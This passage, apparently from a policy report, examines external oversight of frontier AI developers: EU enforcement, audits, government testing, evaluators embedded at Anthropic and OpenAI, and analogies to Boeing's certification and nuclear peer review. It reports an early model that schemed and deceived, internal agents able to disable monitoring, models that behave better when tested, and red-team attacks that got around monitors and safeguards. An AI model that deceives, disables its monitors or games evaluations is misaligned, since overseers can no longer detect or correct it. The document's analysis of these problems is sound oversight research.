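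The office sent its first requests within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq to 29 August. Mätzler's firm represents developers in Europe, so he probably knows when the letters arrived. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* reports that they went to more than 30 companies and concerned safety and copyright. Mondaq instead reports that the 30 or so companies were those that had not published summaries of their training data, and that the questions about safety went to a separate group, which the Commission did not name. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identifies OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients.

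On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. It had not previously raised a recall in connection with particular incidents, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on what developers tell it. By early December it did not appear to have fined a developer or restricted a model under these rules.

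A fine of 3 per cent of turnover equals about eleven days' sales. Suppose a new model would raise a company's revenue by 10 per cent, and the company can avoid the fine only by delaying the release. The fine then equals the extra revenue from almost 16 weeks of sales:

0.03 × 52 ÷ 0.10 = 15.6 weeks

If the company were sure it would be fined, it would do better to accept any delay that cost less than the fine. If it thought the chance of a fine was one in five, it would accept a delay of only about three weeks. Losing the European market would hurt the company much more than a fine, but a recall would also hurt every European business that had built products on the model, so the Commission has reasons to hesitate before ordering one.

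The Act is weakest on models that a company does not release. Its duties apply mainly to models on the European market, and it is still unsettled how far they apply to a model that only employees use. One of the two models in the Hugging Face breach was unreleased.

### Who audits, and who hires the auditor

An auditor checks whether a company does what it has promised or what the law requires. Illinois's SB 315 provides for yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. California's legislature passed a similar requirement in 2024 as part of a broader bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

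Audits can fail when the company chooses the auditor. In 2011, Facebook agreed with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to have outsiders assess its privacy controls every two years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, which told the FTC in 2017 that the controls had worked effectively over the previous two years. During that period, Facebook had learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users. A new order in 2019 gave the FTC a say in choosing the assessor and barred the assessor from relying mainly on what Facebook's managers said. Legislators could apply both provisions to audits of AI developers.

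Two Californian bills introduced in 2025 concern outside reviewers of AI. As introduced, SB 813 would have had the state designate private organisations to certify AI models, and certification would have given developers a defence in some injury lawsuits. Developers would have had a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to choose the most lenient organisation, much as a hospital can switch commercial biosafety committees. AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. This can expose dishonest auditors, but it would not stop developers from hiring the most lenient honest auditor.

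Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Each company promised to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), it creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding".

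Under the accord quoted in the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, an outside auditor is to assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". A company could pass with a monitor that catches only half of all dangerous behaviour, if its staff never meant it to catch more. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the accord does not require anyone to publish the findings. The signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", which will make it harder for them to oppose a compulsory audit later.

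### Government laboratories that test by agreement

Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release. Taxpayers fund both, and developers do not choose their staff, so in these two respects they are more independent than most auditors. But neither can require a company to provide a model, and the company largely decides when they get access and for how long.

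OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor in 2024. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that three more companies have since agreed to share early versions of their models. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary programme for the government to examine frontier models before public release. A briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), contrasts that order with the accord that followed three months later, which the president described as "self-policing".

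The change shows how quickly a government laboratory without a statutory basis can lose political support. Politics can also affect which results it publishes. When CAISI reported in 2025 that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable than American ones and easier for attackers to hijack, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the report as evidence of American dominance. The tests may have been sound, but it is hard to tell whether CAISI would publish an equally blunt comparison of two American companies as long as those companies can stop cooperating.

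### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Neither company was legally required to do so.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that a team from METR had started work. According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, the six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may object to these publicly without revealing the redacted content.

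Reuters had reported earlier that week that both companies wanted considerable control over what reviewers could publish, though one of its sources said Anthropic had become more open during the talks. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the August Risk Report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

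OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. METR will look at OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, while Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. The team will examine training, testing and internal use.

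Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of access in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can study several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides on requests for further access, though Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information, but the full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation.

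The agreement also forbids Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. If its staff found that an unreleased model was deceiving its monitors, they could tell the committee but not the public. Oversight of these models therefore depends on the directors, much as internal audit does.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints that this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell the company before any substantive conversation. This is a serious weakness because an employee with a warning about a manager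 may prefer to say nothing.

OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the access, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord is much less demanding than the pledge, so OpenAI can fulfil it more easily.

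| Reviewer | Who chooses and pays | Access | Models before release | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Public body with public money | Can demand documents and evaluate a model | Unsettled for models used only internally | May publicise some enforcement measures |
| British and American testing bodies | Governments | By agreement with each developer | Yes, when the developer shares them | Usually summaries |
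| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic chooses; METR raises its own money | Like that of internal risk teams, with exceptions | Yes | No veto; narrow redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic chooses and pays | More limited than METR's, at an early stage | Planned | More limited than METR's |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI approves staff and covers computing, but pays no fee | Selected models, tests and records | At least one | Nothing on internal-only models; other redactions possible |
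| Auditor under the White House Accord | Each company decides | Not specified | Controls during training are included | Not required |

Accenture's position is the most awkward. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the consulting firm already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded reviewers should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A damaging report by Accenture's specialists could put far more of the firm's income at risk than the review fee, though the specialists may be excellent and a large firm may be able to supply more staff than a non-profit.

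An evaluator that refuses payment still has some reason to be tactful if it wants to be invited back. Transluce, for example, hopes to return to OpenAI in early 2027 with broader access, though the two have not settled the details. The right to describe refused requests helps counter this incentive, because a company that withdrew access after a critical report would have to expect questions about it.

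### What outsiders have found

The embedded teams have only just started, so most of the evidence comes from earlier and narrower reviews. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. METR's October review of OpenAI's monitoring, conducted with Redwood Research, found similar flaws. Both reviews were substantive because the reviewers tried to defeat a safeguard instead of reading a description of it.

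Outside reviewers can also tell the public whether a redaction matters. METR (2026) reviewed the complete version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. Among other things, METR judged how much Anthropic had left out of the public version and whether it agreed with the stated reasons. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR used five passages that the public could not read, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Readers of that review have to trust METR about the missing passages, but that is better than having to trust only Anthropic, which wrote them.

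In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so readily that Apollo advised against using it, even inside the company. Anthropic was free to ignore the advice or keep it private. It published the advice with the finished model and said it had since dealt with the problem. This is one of the few public cases in which an outside group recommended against a model before its release.

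Government testers have found flaws too. In 2025, CAISI found two previously unknown security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Together they could have let an attacker take control of the user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Later that year, the British institute reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. Its experts needed about ten minutes to get around one model's biological safeguards and more than seven hours for another model released six months later, so the safeguards were improving. The institute's simulations of GPT-6 Astra also gave less reassuring results than OpenAI's own tests.

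All these reviewers worked with models, people and documents that a company had agreed to show them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before its release could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which happened much earlier in development. A model may do its worst damage while the company is using it internally. Much of the risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as whether monitors cover every use and how staff respond to alerts. Some models can detect when they are being tested, so they may behave better in tests than in ordinary use.

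### Inquiries after an accident

Officials who investigate an accident know what to look for, a victim may cooperate, and the company finds it harder to refuse their requests. But the harm has already happened, and officials can investigate only accidents that somebody noticed or admitted.

The FTC has opened an industry-wide investigation of AI developers. The agency can compel companies to produce documents and testimony, and it can sue over unfair or deceptive practices. A company that advertises protections it does not have may be deceiving its customers, so a published safety framework could have legal force even where no AI law enforces it.

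California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. The article describes the breach as one of 80 known incidents. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found.

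If Bonta wins, a court could forbid a developer to continue testing models in a particular way, which no American AI regulator can do, though this might take years. Because some of the evidence in the case comes from OpenAI's own reports, including one that agents inside the company could disable monitoring, lawyers for other companies may advise their clients to write less down. Compulsory incident reports would reduce this problem, because companies could then also be penalized for failing to report.

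The Australian parliamentary inquiry into the Medicare breach has less power. Legislators can question witnesses and publish what they learn, but they cannot fine OpenAI or order it to change a test, and they would struggle to force an executive to travel from California. The inquiry also depended on OpenAI to report the breach, so investigations that begin after an incident cannot make up for weak reporting rules.

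### Capacity, secrecy and speed

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says of METR's team that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time trying to keep up with documents. In his experience, a small audit team finds real problems in the areas it reaches and nothing in the rest, and people then mistake that lack of findings for reassurance. Krell works for a company that sells security services, but the difference in funding supports his point. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, an amount Anthropic brings in roughly every nine hours at its third-quarter rate.

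A small team can still be useful, since one METR employee needed only three weeks to find weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring. If such a team finds no faults, however, that result means little unless the reviewers also explain how much they examined. METR used to be cautious about this role. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it denied having claimed to audit anything or to provide meaningful oversight, and said that doing more would depend partly on whether governments required access and whether it could hire the right people. It now has access at Anthropic, though still by invitation.

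Companies have reason to worry that outsiders will leak trade secrets or dangerous methods, or that thieves will steal them from outside evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Evaluators can reduce this danger by working on the company's own premises and equipment. But a reviewer may need information that the company considers a trade secret in order to judge a risk, as one of Reuters' sources said of the disputes over redactions. If the company decides what counts as a secret, it can also hide bad results. METR's right to challenge redactions in public partly addresses this problem, but a regulator who could read the hidden passages and rule on disputes would address it better.

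Outside review is also often late. Anthropic published its August Risk Report on 14 August, and METR's reviews of two of its sections appeared on 20 October and 5 November, 67 and 83 days later. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 in the meantime. A law could make companies wait for outside review, as the American biology policy makes researchers wait up to 90 days for a federal review. But at $130 million a week, a 90-day wait would cost Anthropic about $1.7 billion for one model, and the company would lobby hard against such a law.

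Reviewers can avoid much of the delay by starting before the company has finished. METR evaluated Opus 5.5 before its release and published a summary on 22 September, the day the model went on sale. Customers could read this outside assessment that day, but Anthropic had already decided to sell the model.

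## Supervised self-review, and why insiders and outsiders miss different things

Anthropic's staff knew far more about Claude Opus 5.5 than METR could learn before the release, but METR's evaluators had nothing to gain from the launch. People inside an organisation see more than outsiders, and usually notice a problem early and understand it well. But they are less free to object, because they have reasons to keep quiet, such as loyalty to colleagues, fear for their jobs and the wish to finish the project.

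A government can try to combine self-regulation with external oversight by requiring an organisation to review its own work and supervising that review. Aircraft makers and nuclear power companies have worked this way for decades, and investigators have documented the results far better than anyone has for dual-use research.

### What two reviews can catch

An invented example shows how much a second review can add. Suppose 1,000 projects each have one serious flaw. Insiders notice 90 per cent of the flaws but act on only half of those they notice, so they stop 450. Outsiders notice only 50 per cent but act on 95 per cent of those, so they stop 475. If both groups review every project independently, a flaw survives only when both fail to stop it:

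1 − (0.55 × 0.525) ≈ 0.71

Together, insiders and outsiders stop about 711 flaws, far more than either group alone. But this assumes that outsiders are as likely to catch a flaw the insiders let through as any other flaw, which is realistic only if the outsiders examine the work themselves.

Suppose the outsiders read only the file that the insiders prepared. The insiders let 550 flaws through, 450 they noticed and 100 they missed. The file is unlikely to mention the 100. If it contains signs of one in five of the 450, the outsiders can catch at most 90 flaws, and at their usual rate they stop about 43. The second review adds 4 percentage points instead of 26, although the outsiders are as competent and as willing to object as before.

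Insiders may also relax because they know someone else will check. If they act on only 20 per cent of the flaws they notice, the two reviews together stop about 57 per cent, even when the outsiders have full access.

A safe way for employees to contact the outsiders has the opposite effect. Suppose the outsiders have full access and also hear about 150 of the 450 flaws that insiders noticed and let pass. They act on 95 per cent of those reports and catch other flaws at their usual rate, which raises the total to about 780 without any extra inspectors.

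### Persuasion first, with penalties in reserve

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite propose that regulators arrange their responses in a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, warnings and fines higher up, and the loss of a licence near the top. An article on the strategy, *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement*, explains that inspectors begin at the bottom and become tougher only when a business does not show willingness to comply. Once it starts complying, they return to milder measures.

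A US agency that funds biology research might begin by advising a university's review committee, then add conditions to a grant, suspend the grant, and finally bar the university from funding. A university that believes the agency would go that far will usually resolve the problem early, so the agency can spend most of its time giving advice.

Braithwaite later added a pyramid of supports, in which regulators encourage good practice as well as punish bad. Industry leaders improve on the existing standard and then pull laggards up towards it. He also proposed a version for poor countries, whose governments struggle to escalate alone against powerful corporations and need other organisations to add pressure.

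The pyramid works less well when the possible harm is very large. A regulator who begins with persuasion gives the firm a second chance, which is sensible when a factory files a report late but much less so when the first violation could start a pandemic. The regulator also has to know what the firm is doing before it can respond.

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) studies rules that make firms plan how to reach a public goal but let them choose the means. A government could instead require a particular technology, such as a filter, or set a limit on pollution and measure it. Planning rules are most useful when firms differ too much for one technology to suit them all and regulators cannot easily measure the result. Both conditions hold for dual-use research. Canada has a planning rule that requires laboratories to submit a plan for managing dual-use risks, and California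 has one that requires AI developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation is stricter, because the regulator must approve each firm's rules.

Planning rules do not save regulators the effort of inspection. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that regulators have to intervene at several stages, and that it is often unclear what "good management" means. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash say that such strategies deserve more attention, but that the results are unlikely to be large or reliable enough for environmental policy to rest mainly on them. Their warning applies more strongly to dual-use research, because its risks are harder to measure than a factory's emissions.

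### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

For more than 50 years, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has relied on people in the aircraft industry to do part of its certification work. In October 2018 and March 2019, two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

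The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that about 1,500 Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, checked the company's designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid and supervised them. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

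Democratic staff wrote that report, but regulators from several countries reached similar conclusions about the FAA's supervision in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). They counted 45 FAA employees in the office overseeing Boeing, including 24 engineers, or about one engineer for every 60 representatives. The FAA at first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review but later delegated those too. According to Insurance Journal (2019), the review found that too few FAA specialists had worked on the new design and that they "had inadequate awareness" of the system.

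Boeing's representatives had noticed some of the problems. In 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 a representative questioned how pilots would cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Colleagues explained the concerns away or made minor changes, and nobody told the FAA. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, but a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected activation in a simulator, and had found the condition "catastrophic". Several representatives knew of this result but had no specific duty to pass it on.

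These were the kind of flaws that insiders notice and let pass, and the FAA was unlikely to find them in the documents it received. In 2013, Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. One of the authorised representatives also agreed. Three years later, the FAA let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, not knowing that Boeing had made the system more powerful that same day.

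Changes to the delegation system had made it easier to stay silent. Before 2005, the FAA appointed engineers as representatives, and they dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under the newer system, Boeing appointed them and its managers handled much of the communication, so FAA specialists received fewer inquiries. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that under the old one, representatives expected to lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who answered reported "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

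FAA staff were less free to object than the outsiders in the invented example. FAA managers overruled their specialists and sided with Boeing on a rudder cable problem in the MAX and on lightning protection in the 787. In a later survey, 56 per cent of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff in the FAA's safety organisation responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to reply. A government auditor had also found that the FAA's checks on delegated work often identified minor matters such as paperwork errors, much as inspections of ethics boards do.

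Penalties did little to deter Boeing either. In 2015 it agreed to pay $12 million to settle 13 FAA cases and investigations, with up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. In 2018, Boeing made $12 million in gross profit about every five hours. The FAA could have refused to certify the MAX, but it would have needed to know about the danger.

This doesn't prove that delegation itself caused the crashes. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while manufacturers did most of the certification work, and both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the MAX had complied with the rules. In January 2020, a committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary judged the system generally effective and recommended improvements. But the inquiries show that a supervisor with a good safety record, legal authority and hundreds of helpers inside a company can still miss a danger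 that some of those helpers had pointed out to their colleagues.

### What Congress changed

The House committee presented a reform bill in its *Opening Statements from Chairs DeFazio and Larsen During Full T&I Committee Markup* (2020). That December, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before delegating its approval. It must also approve each person who acts on its behalf at manufacturers of large airliners. These people can speak to the FAA directly, and managers who interfere with them face penalties.

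These provisions match the failures closely, but they did not remove the pressure. An expert panel required by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff decisions. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. The fault was in manufacturing rather than design, and the FAA responded by barring Boeing from increasing MAX production. For a company with thousands of unfilled orders, this was a much stronger sanction than a $12 million fine.

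### Nuclear plants that inspect each other

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) explains that they acted on the advice of a panel appointed by President Carter. INPO works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can order them to close.

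INPO belongs to the industry. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington research organisation, chief executives and other senior managers sit on its board. Its staff visit each plant with engineers from other companies, who can recognise a badly run control room. The industry helps to write the standards, but INPO has the final say.

In a closed session each year, INPO shows the chief executives a ranking of their plants from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. The executives all have a reason to care about the lowest-ranked plant, because another serious accident could turn the public against every reactor in the country. Federal law also makes reactor owners share the cost of a large accident at any plant. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* attributes the industry's support for INPO to the recognition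 that one utility's actions affect all the others. The blogger Devanney, who is hostile to the NRC, claims that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance.

The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), credits this sense of shared danger with a striking improvement in how companies ran their plants. The best-known test came at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. INPO, the industry's inspector, had understood the problem early and criticised the plant for years without getting its owner to change enough. The owner acted only after the NRC, the regulator, shut the plant in March 1987 on learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's directors that their management had failed, and the company's two most senior executives soon left.

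In Camacho, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, praises INPO's process as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". INPO also helped the NRC prepare *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) on nuclear safety. Camacho's article adds that the United States has had no nuclear accident since the industry founded INPO. That record is encouraging, but the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979 and operators gained experience, so it is hard to tell how much INPO contributed. INPO keeps its plant evaluations confidential, which encourages frankness but also prevents outsiders from checking its judgement.

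The two inspectorates can also miss the same thing. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had built up over years, and company staff, INPO and the NRC had all had opportunities to catch it. A second review adds less protection when both sets of reviewers trust the same maintenance records than when they check the plant independently.

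Nuclear staff do not always feel able to speak up either. In *NRC Safety Culture* (2017), the Union of Concerned Scientists accepts that the NRC has made plant owners repair workplaces where employees were afraid to raise problems, but argues that many of the NRC's own employees do not trust their managers. The group has long criticised the NRC, though its complaint resembles what FAA staff said about their own agency.

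### Which conditions carry over

The two industries suggest four conditions for supervised self-review. Two cases are too few to prove that any one of them is essential.

| Condition | Boeing before 2020 | Nuclear power | US pathogen research | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible penalty | Small fines | Closure of a plant | Loss of federal grants; much weaker for private laboratories | Large fines and recalls possible in the EU; small fines in California |
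| Shared fate | Weak | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| Protected dissent | Weak | Mixed | Rewards for reporting fraud, but pressure from senior scientists | Some legal protection; restricted contact with outside assessors |
| Direct access to evidence | Weak on MCAS | Strong | Mostly files | Good at some companies, by invitation |

A severe penalty may not be credible if imposing it would cause widespread disruption. The NRC can close one plant and leave the rest of a utility's customers with electricity, whereas few airlines could quickly replace a grounded fleet. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, following China, the EU and Canada. The EU's threat to recall an AI model has the same weakness as a threat to ground a fleet. A federal agency can cut off one laboratory's grant much more easily, so this kind of penalty is more credible in publicly funded biology than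 in AI.

Scientists can suffer for one another's mistakes. The 2014 funding pause followed accidents at government laboratories, but it stopped flu research at universities that had no part in them. But virologists also compete to publish first, and no inspectorate ranks their laboratories in front of their university presidents. Because there are hundreds of institutions, each can reasonably expect its own conduct to have little effect on the field's reputation.

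INPO has only 27 members, and the leading AI companies are also few enough to inspect one another. A bad accident at one could bring strict laws for all of them, and OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own records. But a rival's accident can also bring a company new customers. Most nuclear utilities had their own territories, so they lost nothing by letting an engineer from another state watch a shift. An OpenAI engineer inside Anthropic would see trade secrets. Competition law could also limit what the companies agree to do together, and foreign developers might not join.

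Even the nuclear industry is finding it harder to get every company into INPO. Camacho reports that several reactor start-ups are reluctant to join, and an INPO executive says in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* that INPO has had little communication with some new vendors. James Ellis (2015), a former head of INPO, asked in the title of a talk why the industry's self-regulation worked and why others could not replicate it. In 2011, the commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a similar body for offshore drilling, in addition to strong federal regulation. It warned that the industry's lobbying group should not run the body, but that group set up the new centre within months.

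People on both sides of the review need protection when they dissent. In biology, rewards for reporting false attestations help with fraud but not with honest disagreements about risk, which were mostly what Boeing's representatives had. OpenAI's rule on unapproved contact between its employees and Apollo Research resembles the layer of managers between Boeing's representatives and the FAA, and OpenAI could easily remove the rule.

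Outside evaluators can get direct evidence more easily in AI than in biology. They can run new tests on the same model the company tested, at modest cost and with suitable containment. Repeating an experiment with an altered virus is expensive, and each repetition risks an accident. Federal reviewers of risky biology will mostly work from files, but they could learn more by interviewing laboratory staff separately and reading the notebooks.

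The comparison also fails because aircraft and reactors have decades of operating data. INPO can rank plants partly because inspectors broadly agree on what a well-run reactor looks like. Nobody can rank laboratories by how many pandemics they have prevented, and AI systems change so quickly that practices that were good a year ago may miss new dangers. Inspectors in aviation and nuclear power also share the details of every failure so that other operators can avoid it, but in dual-use research those details may give terrorists the information they need.

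Both industries also improved their supervision after accidents revealed its flaws. The FAA could keep every American MAX on the ground while Boeing repaired the design. But nobody could recall a published method for making a virus more transmissible, or an AI model that people have already downloaded. Regulators of dual-use research and AI therefore have less room to begin with persuasion, and more reason to examine the evidence themselves before the work goes ahead.
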